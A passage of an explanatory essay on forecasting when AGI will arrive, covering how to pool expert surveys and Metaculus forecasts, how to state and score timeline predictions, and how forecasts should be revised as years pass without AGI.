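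Averaging experts' probabilities allows for the possibility that any one of them is right, but it gives little weight to strong opinions. Adamczewski illustrates this with two people who give chances of 1% and 10%. Their average is 5.5%, and if the lower answer drops to 0.1%, the average drops only to 5.05%. The geometric mean drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if the person giving the lower answer knows that the chance is one in a thousand, but a serious fault if that person is overconfident.

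The geometric mean doesn't work on the survey as it stands, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the combined odds zero, no matter how many other respondents think arrival is likely. When Adamczewski replaced extreme answers with milder ones, the geometric mean roughly matched the ordinary average only if he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. He thinks this discards too much, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

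Averaging years is even worse. The mean answer for when the chance of HLMI would reach 90% was about 457,000 years away, because a few people gave enormous numbers.

### Adamczewski's later median

Adamczewski's preferred analysis puts even odds 26 years later than the published HLMI date:

| Answers | Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
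| FAOL | Gamma curves, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL, weighted equally | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His FAOL median of 2110 is slightly earlier than the published 2116. Most respondents' curves put FAOL at almost certain by 2500, but a minority stay so low that the average does not reach 80% until 2843.

The combined median of 2073 is later than the researchers' HLMI date mainly because half the weight now goes to FAOL. It doesn't mean that their HLMI date should have been 2073. The range is narrower mainly because Adamczewski uses medians, which give less probability to very early and very late dates. He has only moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that medians are better than averages.

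He merges them because HLMI and FAOL should mean nearly the same thing, and because people can otherwise quote whichever date they like. He checked 20 works that cite the survey, and seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This selective reporting is a problem because it makes researchers seem more confident of a date in the 2040s than they are. But the equal weights are arbitrary, and a merged date hides how a change of wording can move the answer by two generations. For a forecast of HLMI, the HLMI answers are still the natural starting point, but the FAOL answers show how unstable they are.

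### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled range can be wide because each expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree. The 2023 answers give a rough measure of both.

Among HLMI respondents who named years, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a typical respondent's 80% interval covered a factor of ten. Respondents also disagreed about when the chance would reach 50%. The 15th-percentile answer was 7 years and the 85th-percentile answer was 50, a factor of about seven.

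If both spreads are roughly lognormal, the typical respondent's uncertainty has a σ of about 0.90, and the disagreement about medians has a σ of about 0.95. Averaging everyone's probabilities adds the variances:

√(0.90² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.31

With a median of 20 years, this gives an 80% interval from about 4 to 107 years. The example forecast, with a σ of 1.26, runs from 4 to 100 years. It is therefore about as wide as an average of AI researchers' forecasts, and about half of the variance in such an average would come from disagreement among the researchers. The calculation is approximate because the median answers to three questions may not describe any one person.

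A forecaster who can't tell which researchers are right should keep the full width of the pooled range, but one with good reason to distrust some of them should use a narrower range, perhaps with a different median. Copying the pooled curve treats all the researchers as equally credible, even if the evidence about AI favours some of them over others.

The disagreement about FAOL is more extreme. For 2080 and 2100, respondents fall into two large clusters, one giving FAOL almost no chance and the other treating it as almost certain, so an average near 50% describes very few of them. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, the median chance by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the responses give less than 1% and another quarter give more than 60%. He cautions that some of this spread comes from the wording, so the same person might have given a very different answer to a differently worded question.

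Researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought their HLMI dates differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

Published charts can add to the confusion. The narrow band around the 2023 curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it narrowed because more people took part. A band covering 95% of individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart.

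### The 2026 panel without its condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their dates on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% removes the condition:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
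| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5% (50 ÷ 80). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so a straight line between the dates for those two chances gives 2057, and a lognormal curve through them gives 2056. The 90% year, if there is one, must fall after 2100, as it does in the example forecast.

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, but their conditional median was 2047. If their answers spread out in the same proportions as the experts', their forecast reaches a 50% chance in about 2053.

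These dates are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives unconditional chances of 86%, 16% and 25% by 2050, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the experts who were surest of AGI this century also gave it the highest conditional chance by 2050. That seems broadly plausible, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

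The panelists were also predicting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a system meets the definition. Judging by the arguments over GPT-6 Astra, agreement may take years. A majority could also agree too early, for example after an impressive launch, though the strict definition makes this less likely. If agreement lags by three years, the experts' even-odds date for the system itself would be about 2054.

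Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport. After a reader commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, to object to how the institute had presented an earlier question about rapid AI progress by 2030, the institute changed its report. It now says that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. That differs from a 23% chance that the scenario comes true, because someone could be sure that AI progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The AGI question is less confusing because it is about the chance that a majority will agree, but it still depends on the panel's judgement.

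The panel's date of about 2057 is 15 years later than AI Impacts' latest date for HLMI, even though the panel considered an easier threshold and answered more than a year later. Several differences could explain this. The panel includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists. AI Impacts asked its HLMI respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and it averaged their probabilities, which gives more weight to a minority with early dates. Who is surveyed and how can matter more than the difficulty of the threshold.

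On average, the same experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to agriculture's. Their median chance of AGI by 2039, under the institute's definition, was only about 20%. A few high answers can pull an average above a median, but the gap also suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society without being better than top professionals at every office job.

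### Who answers, and how well they predict

Most invited researchers don't take part. AI Impacts received answers from 15% of those it contacted in 2023. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that such a survey could represent the field, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored it.

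In *FAQ*, Katja Grace responds to the charge that worried researchers dominated the 2023 survey's results. She notes that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people had little reason to decline because of their views on risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also cites an analysis suggesting that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. These are good answers to the charge, but they are less reassuring about dates, because even with a normal response rate, most of the field's opinions remain unknown.

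Grace found that some groups were less likely to respond. Women, about a tenth of those invited, were only 66% as likely to take part as invited researchers overall, and they expected less extreme outcomes from AI. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they made up a third of the people invited, correcting for their lower response rate would make the average date less than a year earlier.

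The shortage of people from the leading AI companies may matter more. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. These employees know more about unreleased systems, and many expect AGI sooner, but they also have financial reasons to believe in their products. Including more of them would probably make the survey's date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

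Experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. The 2026 panel's predictions about METR's time horizons show how they can underestimate progress. In April the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. (Naam puts the same model at four hours.)

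The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to defend. They gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their forecast for 2026 implied a doubling every seven months, but they allowed another three or four years for the 1.2 doublings from 3.4 to eight hours. They therefore expected each doubling to take at least four times as long from 2027. A chip shortage might slow progress in the early 2030s, but it doesn't explain such a sharp slowdown so soon. If the experts used similar reasoning about AGI, their dates are probably too late.

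Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds errors in the same direction over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters' better records on geopolitics are therefore a weaker reason to move from the experts' AGI dates towards theirs.

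Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about whether high scores lead to machines that can do every job.

The evidence of underestimation is a reason to move the 2042 date for HLMI earlier, particularly because the answers date from December 2024. It is unclear how far to move it, since errors in forecasting software tests over 18 months are weak evidence of how long machines will take to master every physical task. The panel's date of about 2057 for the easier threshold of cognitive work should move earlier too. A ten-year correction would bring it to 2047, but the surveys don't show whether ten years is too much or too little.

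## How to state the forecast and score it

The wording of a question can move a survey's AGI date by decades, so a forecaster who publishes a date should publish the wording with it. Readers also need to know when the forecaster made the forecast, what shape the curve has and who will decide that AGI has arrived. Written out in full, the example forecast could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
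| Threshold | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Judge | More than half of a named panel of AI researchers, voting every January |
| Date of forecast | 1 January 2026 |
| 10%, 50% and 90% years | Start of 2030, 2046 and 2126 |
| Chance by fixed years | 26% by the start of 2035, 56% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Never | 5%, with another 5% for arrival after 2126 |
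| Condition | None: wars, bans and busts count |

HLMI suits the example because its threshold includes manual work, so a 10% chance by 2030 is still defensible. The last row is necessary because the example, unlike the AI Impacts question, allows for major disruption to science.

The choice of judge matters most when people disagree, as they did over GPT-6 Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to a majority of its panel, but its announcement gives two definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets it at the best human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system could meet the easier definition years before the harder one, and someone quoting the panel's median could pair it with either definition.

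Even "by 2030" is ambiguous. The example gives AGI a 10% chance by the start of that year and 13% by the end.

By contrast, "AGI in 2046, plus or minus ten years" has no threshold, no judge and no probability for the range. The example forecast above gives only a 34% chance to the years from 2036 to 2056, with 29% for earlier dates and 37% for later ones or never. Most people would probably read "plus or minus ten years" to mean that the range is very likely.

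### Shorter versions

Few people will repeat a seven-row table, so a one-sentence summary is useful. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points on the curve rather than the 50% year alone. For the 2023 survey, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but will probably be feasible (80%) by 2103. In the same form, the example forecast becomes "AGI is unlikely (20%) by 2033 but will probably have arrived (80%) by 2083".

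This is the best short version because it is hard to mistake for a prediction of one year. Adamczewski also offers a simpler one, that automation is "most likely" between 2048 and 2103, but it loses too much because readers can't tell that the range holds only 60% of the probability. For a pooled forecast, he would also report how much the experts disagreed. The middle half of them gave chances from 25% to 100% that automation would happen by 2103.

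In his Forethought essay, Ord divides a forecast by American presidential terms. Divided this way, the example forecast has about 7% in the current term, 14% in the next and 12% in the one after, which leaves more than two-thirds for later. Presidential terms work better for Kokotajlo's forecast, where three terms cover most of the probability. Decades are more useful for a median in the 2040s.

Ord also imagines a policymaker summing up Kokotajlo's curve by saying that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, that it could be next year or six terms away, and that there is a one in five chance it falls outside even that range. For the example forecast, the equivalent range would be four years to a century. Such a summary is accurate but gives a planner very little to work with.

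He argues against quoting a single year because academics hope people will take it as a median, while most people take it as a deadline after which they can call the forecast wrong. Someone known for saying "2046" will look wrong in 2047 if AGI hasn't arrived, even though they put half the probability after 2046.

### Checking that the numbers agree

A forecaster can catch mistakes by answering the question in two ways, first naming years for fixed probabilities and then, without looking at those answers, giving probabilities for fixed years. AI Impacts got very different dates from the two ways of asking, so a forecaster's own answers may not match either.

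Suppose the example forecaster names 2046 as the 50% year but separately gives a 15% chance by 2035 and 40% by 2050. A lognormal distribution through those two points has its median in 2059. Averaging the two medians would hide the inconsistency. It is better to ask which answer was based on reasons and which was a round number that felt right.

Three other checks are quick. The chance that AGI arrives by a given date plus the chance that it never arrives cannot exceed 100%. An easier threshold cannot have a later date than a harder one that includes it. If the yearly chance implied by the dates rises or falls sharply in some decade, the forecaster should be able to explain why.

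Anyone who fits a curve to the answers should also check how far the curve departs from them. Adamczewski recommends choosing the curve that minimises the log loss:

L = −Σ [p ln(p̂) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave and p̂ is the curve's probability for the same year. Compared with a perfect fit, a curve that gives 99.98% where the forecaster gave 90% adds 0.53 to the loss, while one that gives 60% where the forecaster gave 50% adds only 0.02. Squared error is nearly the same in both cases.

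### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and in the three rules below a lower number is better. All three are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe.

The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the outcome)

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave AGI a 26% chance by 2035 gets a penalty of 1.35 if it arrives by then and 0.30 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. The score for an exact arrival date uses the height of the probability curve at that date.

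The quantile loss, or pinball loss, needs only the years that the forecaster quoted. If q is the year quoted for probability τ, and AGI arrives in year y, then:

loss = τ × (y − q) if AGI arrives after q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if AGI arrives before q

For the 90% year, τ is 0.9, so the loss per year of error is nine times as large when the forecast year is too early as when it is too late. This gives the forecaster a reason to name a year by which AGI has a 90% chance of arriving. The total loss is the sum of the losses for the 10%, 50% and 90% years.

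The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance of arrival by time t, and 1[t ≥ y] is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 afterwards. The CRPS measures the gap between these two functions. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one date, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date was wrong. More generally, it equals twice the quantile loss averaged over every quantile, so it usually ranks forecasts in the same order as the quantile loss.

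### A narrow and a wide forecast, scored on arrival in 2034

Suppose a second forecaster has the same median as the example but much more confidence, with 10%, 50% and 90% years of 2040, 2046 and 2052. AGI then arrives at the start of 2034, eight years after both made their forecasts. The quantile loss can count errors in years or in the logarithm of the waiting time, and the two versions pick different winners:

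| Quoted year | Wide forecast, in years | Narrow forecast, in years | Wide forecast, in log time | Narrow forecast, in log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.1 × 92 = 9.2 | 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total | 15.6 | 13.2 | 0.78 | 1.08 |

The narrow forecaster made the worse mistake, by giving less than a 10% chance to anything before 2040. When the error is measured in years, the penalty for that mistake is 5.4. The wide forecaster gets a larger penalty, 9.2, because their 90% year was 92 years too late, although a late 90% year was the honest way to express a long tail. Using the logarithm of the number of years shrinks this penalty, because 100 years is 12.5 times 8 years, and the logarithm of 12.5 is only 2.5.

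The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better, also ranks the two forecasts differently in years and in log time. If the narrow forecast is a bell curve, it scores 9.4 against the wider forecast's 10.1 in years, but about 0.75 against 0.55 in log time.

The choice between scoring in years and scoring in log time matters mostly if AGI arrives early. Scored in years, the narrow forecast has the lower quantile loss if AGI arrives between mid-2031 and mid-2060. Scored in log time, it has the lower loss only if AGI arrives between late 2036 and late 2059.

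The version in years is still proper. If the example's probabilities are right, the narrow forecast beats the wide one about half the time but scores much worse when AGI comes very late. The expected losses are about 39 for the wide forecast and 48 for the narrow one, so the wide forecaster would come out ahead over hundreds of similar questions. But AGI arrives only once, so the wide forecaster can't count on that average, and the choice of scale may decide which forecaster looks right.

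Log waiting time is the better scale for a forecast like the example, whose uncertainty is symmetric in ratios, because it treats waits half as long and twice as long as expected as equally large errors. Its drawback is that the size of an error depends on the starting date. An arrival in 2034 comes eight years after a forecast made in 2026 but four years after one made in 2030, so people comparing the two forecasts must agree on a common starting date.

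The log score avoids the choice between years and log time, because changing the scale multiplies the height of both curves by the same factor. The wide forecast gave about a 3% chance to arrival during 2034 and the narrow one about 0.4%, so the wide one wins on either scale, with a loss of 3.5 against 5.5. But the log score needs a full curve, and three quoted years don't determine one. It is sensible to name the scoring rule when publishing the forecast, using the log score for the fixed-year probabilities and the quantile loss in log time for the quoted years. The fixed-year probabilities can still be scored if AGI never arrives, whereas any loss counted in years would be infinite.

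### Questions that resolve sooner

The example's first fixed-year probability can be scored in 2035. If AGI has not arrived, the example forecaster scores 0.30, and someone who gave AGI by 2035 a 60% chance scores 0.92. Someone who gave it 5%, which fits a median of 2097, scores 0.05. The result would count heavily against very early dates but would barely help distinguish between medians of 2046 and 2097.

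Forecasters can get feedback sooner by also predicting milestones on the way to AGI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by a definite date, but criticises the company for not defining it precisely and for making no intermediate predictions. It gives its own, more precise version of the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

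Cotra shows how to do better. In January 2026 she published a set of forecasts for the end of the year in Planned Obsolescence. For measurable quantities she gave medians, mostly with 20% and 80% points. In each of five fields she also named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing and a harder one at about 20%. She reviewed these ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence (2026) in mid-August:

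| Field | Task at 80% | State in August | Task at 20% | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film fit for a festival | Not done |
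| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the tally is still compatible with her probabilities. They imply that by the end of the year about four of the five tasks she put at 80% will succeed, and about one of the five she put at 20%. Ten questions are too few to show whether her probabilities were too low. If the five 80% tasks were independent and her probabilities were right, all five would succeed about a third of the time.

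The disputed paper also shows how much one loose definition can change a score. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the results well enough to publish. Cotra's log score for the task is 1.61 if it counts as done and 0.22 if it doesn't. The difference of 1.39 is larger than her combined loss would be if all five of the tasks she gave an 80% chance succeeded.

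She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, but METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so she may never know how accurate that forecast was. Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for a little over $200 billion, which is far above her median but within her 20–80% range.

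### Records so far

The 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed is the most complete test, because it asked 421 people for medians and let them add 80% intervals. If the intervals were the right width, about 80% of them should contain the result.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
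| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, security contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The average is 77%, close to 80%. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the share for that question may be out of date.) But only about a third of the respondents gave usable intervals, and everyone who answered a question was scored against the same outcome. The table therefore amounts to seven tests of calibration. The worst result was on revenue, the question closest to economic use.

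Cotra finished third in that survey even though she overestimated nearly every test score and expected revenue of about $17 billion, so a high rank shows only that a forecaster did better than most of the others.

The expert panel's forecasts for AI performance on hard programming problems were too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved three of them between them. The jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030.

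They did little better on METR's 80% time horizon, where one model nearly reached their year-end forecast in May. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public, whose median forecast was three hours, and a model passed that before the survey closed.

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it is a story, with dates but no probabilities. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario's writers settled on an estimate that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on averaging by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule.

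Other choices mattered as much. The writers had published a time-horizon graph with an error, and progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a corrected version. They also gave AI's speed-up of software research a score of only 17%. One of them explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their starting estimate of the speed-up, and less because of how fast it was growing.

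The scenario's descriptions were even harder to score. The writers counted "frequently updated" models as a success, but a reader who took the phrase to mean daily or weekly retraining gave it a B.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November, they calculated from METR's estimates at Anthropic that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That figure covers only one quantity, so it doesn't mean that the whole scenario is now ahead of schedule. But it does show that it was unsafe to treat the February grade of 65% as a constant pace and delay every later date to match.

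### What a good record says about the 2040s

Forecasters who do well on one-year questions have shown that they can extend current trends and choose sensible error bars, which is a reason to trust their 10% year. A median of 2046 depends far more on how much growth slows after 2030 and on what remains to be done after AI has mastered the tests. Forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late did about equally well in the 2025 survey, so the results don't show whose dates are right.

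Repeated misses in one direction, like the panel's, are a better reason to move an AGI date. They are weaker evidence against a late date like Erdil's, which doesn't depend on slow progress on tests.

Cotra doesn't think that AI reaching her early milestones should automatically raise her odds of more extreme ones, partly because she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. In August, she still thought AI was far from handling tasks like organizing a wedding, which requires months of dealing with caterers, guests and a budget.

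Forecasters with a median in the 2040s should therefore register predictions that people with earlier dates would dispute. They could give the chance that an AI system will run a shop at a profit for a year by 2029, or that the largest training runs will grow less than twofold a year between 2030 and 2032. These questions test two assumptions behind their median, slow progress on messy work and slower growth in computing power, and both questions would resolve more than a decade before 2046.

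## How the estimate should change over time

Someone who forecasts AGI by 2046 will probably change that date several times before then. Some of the change will come from years passing without AGI, which a forecaster can work out in advance. The rest should come from evidence about AI.

### Ten years without AGI

Suppose nobody has built AGI by the start of 2036, and the example forecaster has learned nothing else in the meantime. The forecast gave AGI a 29% chance of arriving before then. The forecaster removes that 29% and scales up the remaining 71% so that it adds up to 100%. If F is the original curve, the new chance of arrival by a later year t is:

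(F(t) − F(2036)) ÷ (1 − F(2036))

The new median is the year when the original curve reaches 29% plus half of 71%, or 64.5%. That happens in about 2058, so ten years without AGI delay the median by 12. The same calculation works for other years:

| No AGI by the start of | 10% year | Median | 90% year | Wait to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2030 | 2046 | 2126 | 20 years |
| 2030 | 2033 | 2049 | 2134 | 19 years |
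| 2036 | 2039 | 2058 | 2152 | 22 years |
| 2046 | 2049 | 2073 | 2184 | 27 years |

People sometimes complain that AGI is always 20 years away. This forecast would keep it roughly 20 years away until the late 2030s, even if the forecaster made no mistakes and changed no assumptions. The 2026 forecast already implies that the median will move to about 2058 if there is no AGI by 2036, so the forecaster can publish that date at the start. Readers in 2036 can then check whether the median moved by the published amount or by more.

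The chance of AGI by a given year falls at the same time, from 50% to 30% for 2046 and from 85% to 79% for 2100.

The 80% interval also widens after ten more years of experience, from 96 years to about 114. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether its uncertainty should shrink after another year of data. A reply on the project's blog said that it should on average, but that it could easily grow if AGI came to look further away, because the probability would then spread over more years in the late tail.

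The mixture behaves differently because the forecaster also learns which account is more likely to be right. The chance of reaching 2036 without AGI was only 20% on the account in which current methods suffice, and 97% on the account in which they don't. Ten years without AGI are therefore about five times as likely on the second account, so they lower the weight on the first from 40% to 12% and move the median to about 2061.

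The weight on current methods falls slowly at first and is still 33% at the start of 2030 and 21% at the start of 2033. A forecaster who has nearly given up on current methods by 2029 only because AGI hasn't arrived has overreacted.

By 2036, forecasters will have learned more than that AGI doesn't exist yet. If AI systems can do almost every office job by then, a median of 2058 would be far too late, and if they have barely improved since 2026, it might be too early. The calculation shows only how much the median should move because time has passed without AGI. Any further revision should be based on other evidence.

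### How far one result should move the date

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision when the forecaster is choosing between two accounts:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation on one account divided by its chance on the other. An observation that is equally likely on both accounts has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change their relative odds, however impressive it is.

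In one test in mid-2026, the best model fully completed only about 3% of non-software tasks that take an office worker a month. A forecaster might give AI a 60% chance of completing 80% of such tasks by the end of 2028 if current methods suffice, and a 20% chance if they don't. Success would then have a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20, or 3. It would raise the odds that current methods suffice from 2:3 to 2:1, increasing the weight on that scenario from 40% to 67%, and would move the median from 2046 to late 2034.

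A failure has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 80, or one half, so the weight falls to 25% and the median moves to late 2054. The medians for success and failure account only for the test result. If AGI has also not arrived by the start of 2029, they become late 2035 and early 2056, respectively.

The revision depends on the 60% and the 20%, which are judgements. A forecaster who put them at 50% and 40% should hardly change the estimate. Someone who chooses them after seeing the result can justify almost any revision, so forecasters should write them down beforehand.

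Software tests give weaker evidence. Developers have put more effort into coding than into any other skill, as Wiblin notes, so forecasters on both sides expect software scores to keep rising. If a result has an 80% chance under the slow account and a 95% chance under the fast one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2.

A good forecast already allows for expected news. A reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update. The reply under Lifland and colleagues' post was that it probably hadn't, because they already expected more powerful models every few months. That is the right response to a model about as good as expected, but an unusually good or bad one should still move the forecast.

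### Changes that forecasters can and can't predict

Before the test of month-long office work, the forecaster can calculate the chance of success as 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 36%. The weight on current methods rises to 67% if the test succeeds and falls to 25% if it fails. The average of these two weights, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is 40%, the same as the starting weight. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already have a reason to raise the weight before the test.

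The same is true of the chance of AGI by a fixed year. The example forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2046. There is a 29% chance that AGI arrives before 2036, which would raise the 2046 probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 30%. The weighted average of the two is still 50%.

A forecaster can expect in 2026 that their median date for AGI will move later, and still have no reason to change it now. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2036 and there is no other news, the median will be later than it was in 2026. Even if the cases where AGI has arrived are included, using the actual arrival date for each, the average is about 2050 instead of 2046. "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update," according to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), but this is true of the average change in the probability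 of a fixed event, not of the median date.

The probability of AGI by a fixed year needn't rise as often as it falls. Each year without AGI will tend to slightly lower the chance of AGI by 2046, and a small chance of a sudden jump to 100% balances those falls. A long run of small falls is therefore normal, and less suspicious than a long run of rises.

If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, the chance that one rises from p to q is at most p ÷ q. For example, at most a fifth of events that start at 10% can ever reach 50%. Half of the events that reach 50% will happen, so if more than a fifth reached it, more than 10% of the original events would happen.

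Lifland's forecasts are a rough test of this. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in 2021 he thought transformative AI had a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By July 2022 he had raised this to about 20%, writing that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests. In January 2026 his median for AGI was January 2035, so he gave it slightly more than even odds of arriving by 2036. A sound forecaster's probability would rise that much at most about one time in five. This suggests he reacted too little at first, although one case can't prove it, and transformative AI and AGI aren't quite the same event.

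According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, although AI may already have been able to do it in 2023. The revision was in the right direction but much too small.

Forecasters who expect their own probability of AGI by 2035 to rise over the next year should raise it now. In the FutureSearch article, the writer admits to feeling roughly this way about the next update. But the direction of a group's past updates is a poor guide, since it can reverse within months. FutureSearch compared 15 forecasters and found that only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

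That agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent judgements would be, because the forecasters read the same news and one another's work. FutureSearch also concedes that some of their definitions match only loosely.

### Metaculus since 2020

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away. About 40 years of that drop came because forecasters moved the expected date earlier. The other five came from time passing, since the wait would have shortened by one year every year even if the expected date had stayed at 2070.

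An early sign of the change came from a second question, about a "weakly general" system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that its median was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. January 2026 passed without such a system, but that alone doesn't show the forecast was bad, because even when a forecast is sound, the event comes after the median date half the time.

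The forecast for the general AI question has since moved both earlier and later. An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) gives a median of April 2030. In late October 2025, the page for the easier question, which Anthony (2020) posted, listed June 2033 for the harder one. The two later rows come from the Metaculus list of AI questions.

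| Copy | 25% date | Median | 75% date | Chance by April 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 50% |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | about 35% |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 | about 33% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | about 46% |

The last column, estimated from a lognormal curve through the 25% date and the median, shows the changes more fairly than the median does. The probability fell by about 15 percentage points during 2025, stayed low until the summer of 2026, then recovered most of the loss in four months. Those moves don't suggest a steady under-reaction like the one before 2025.

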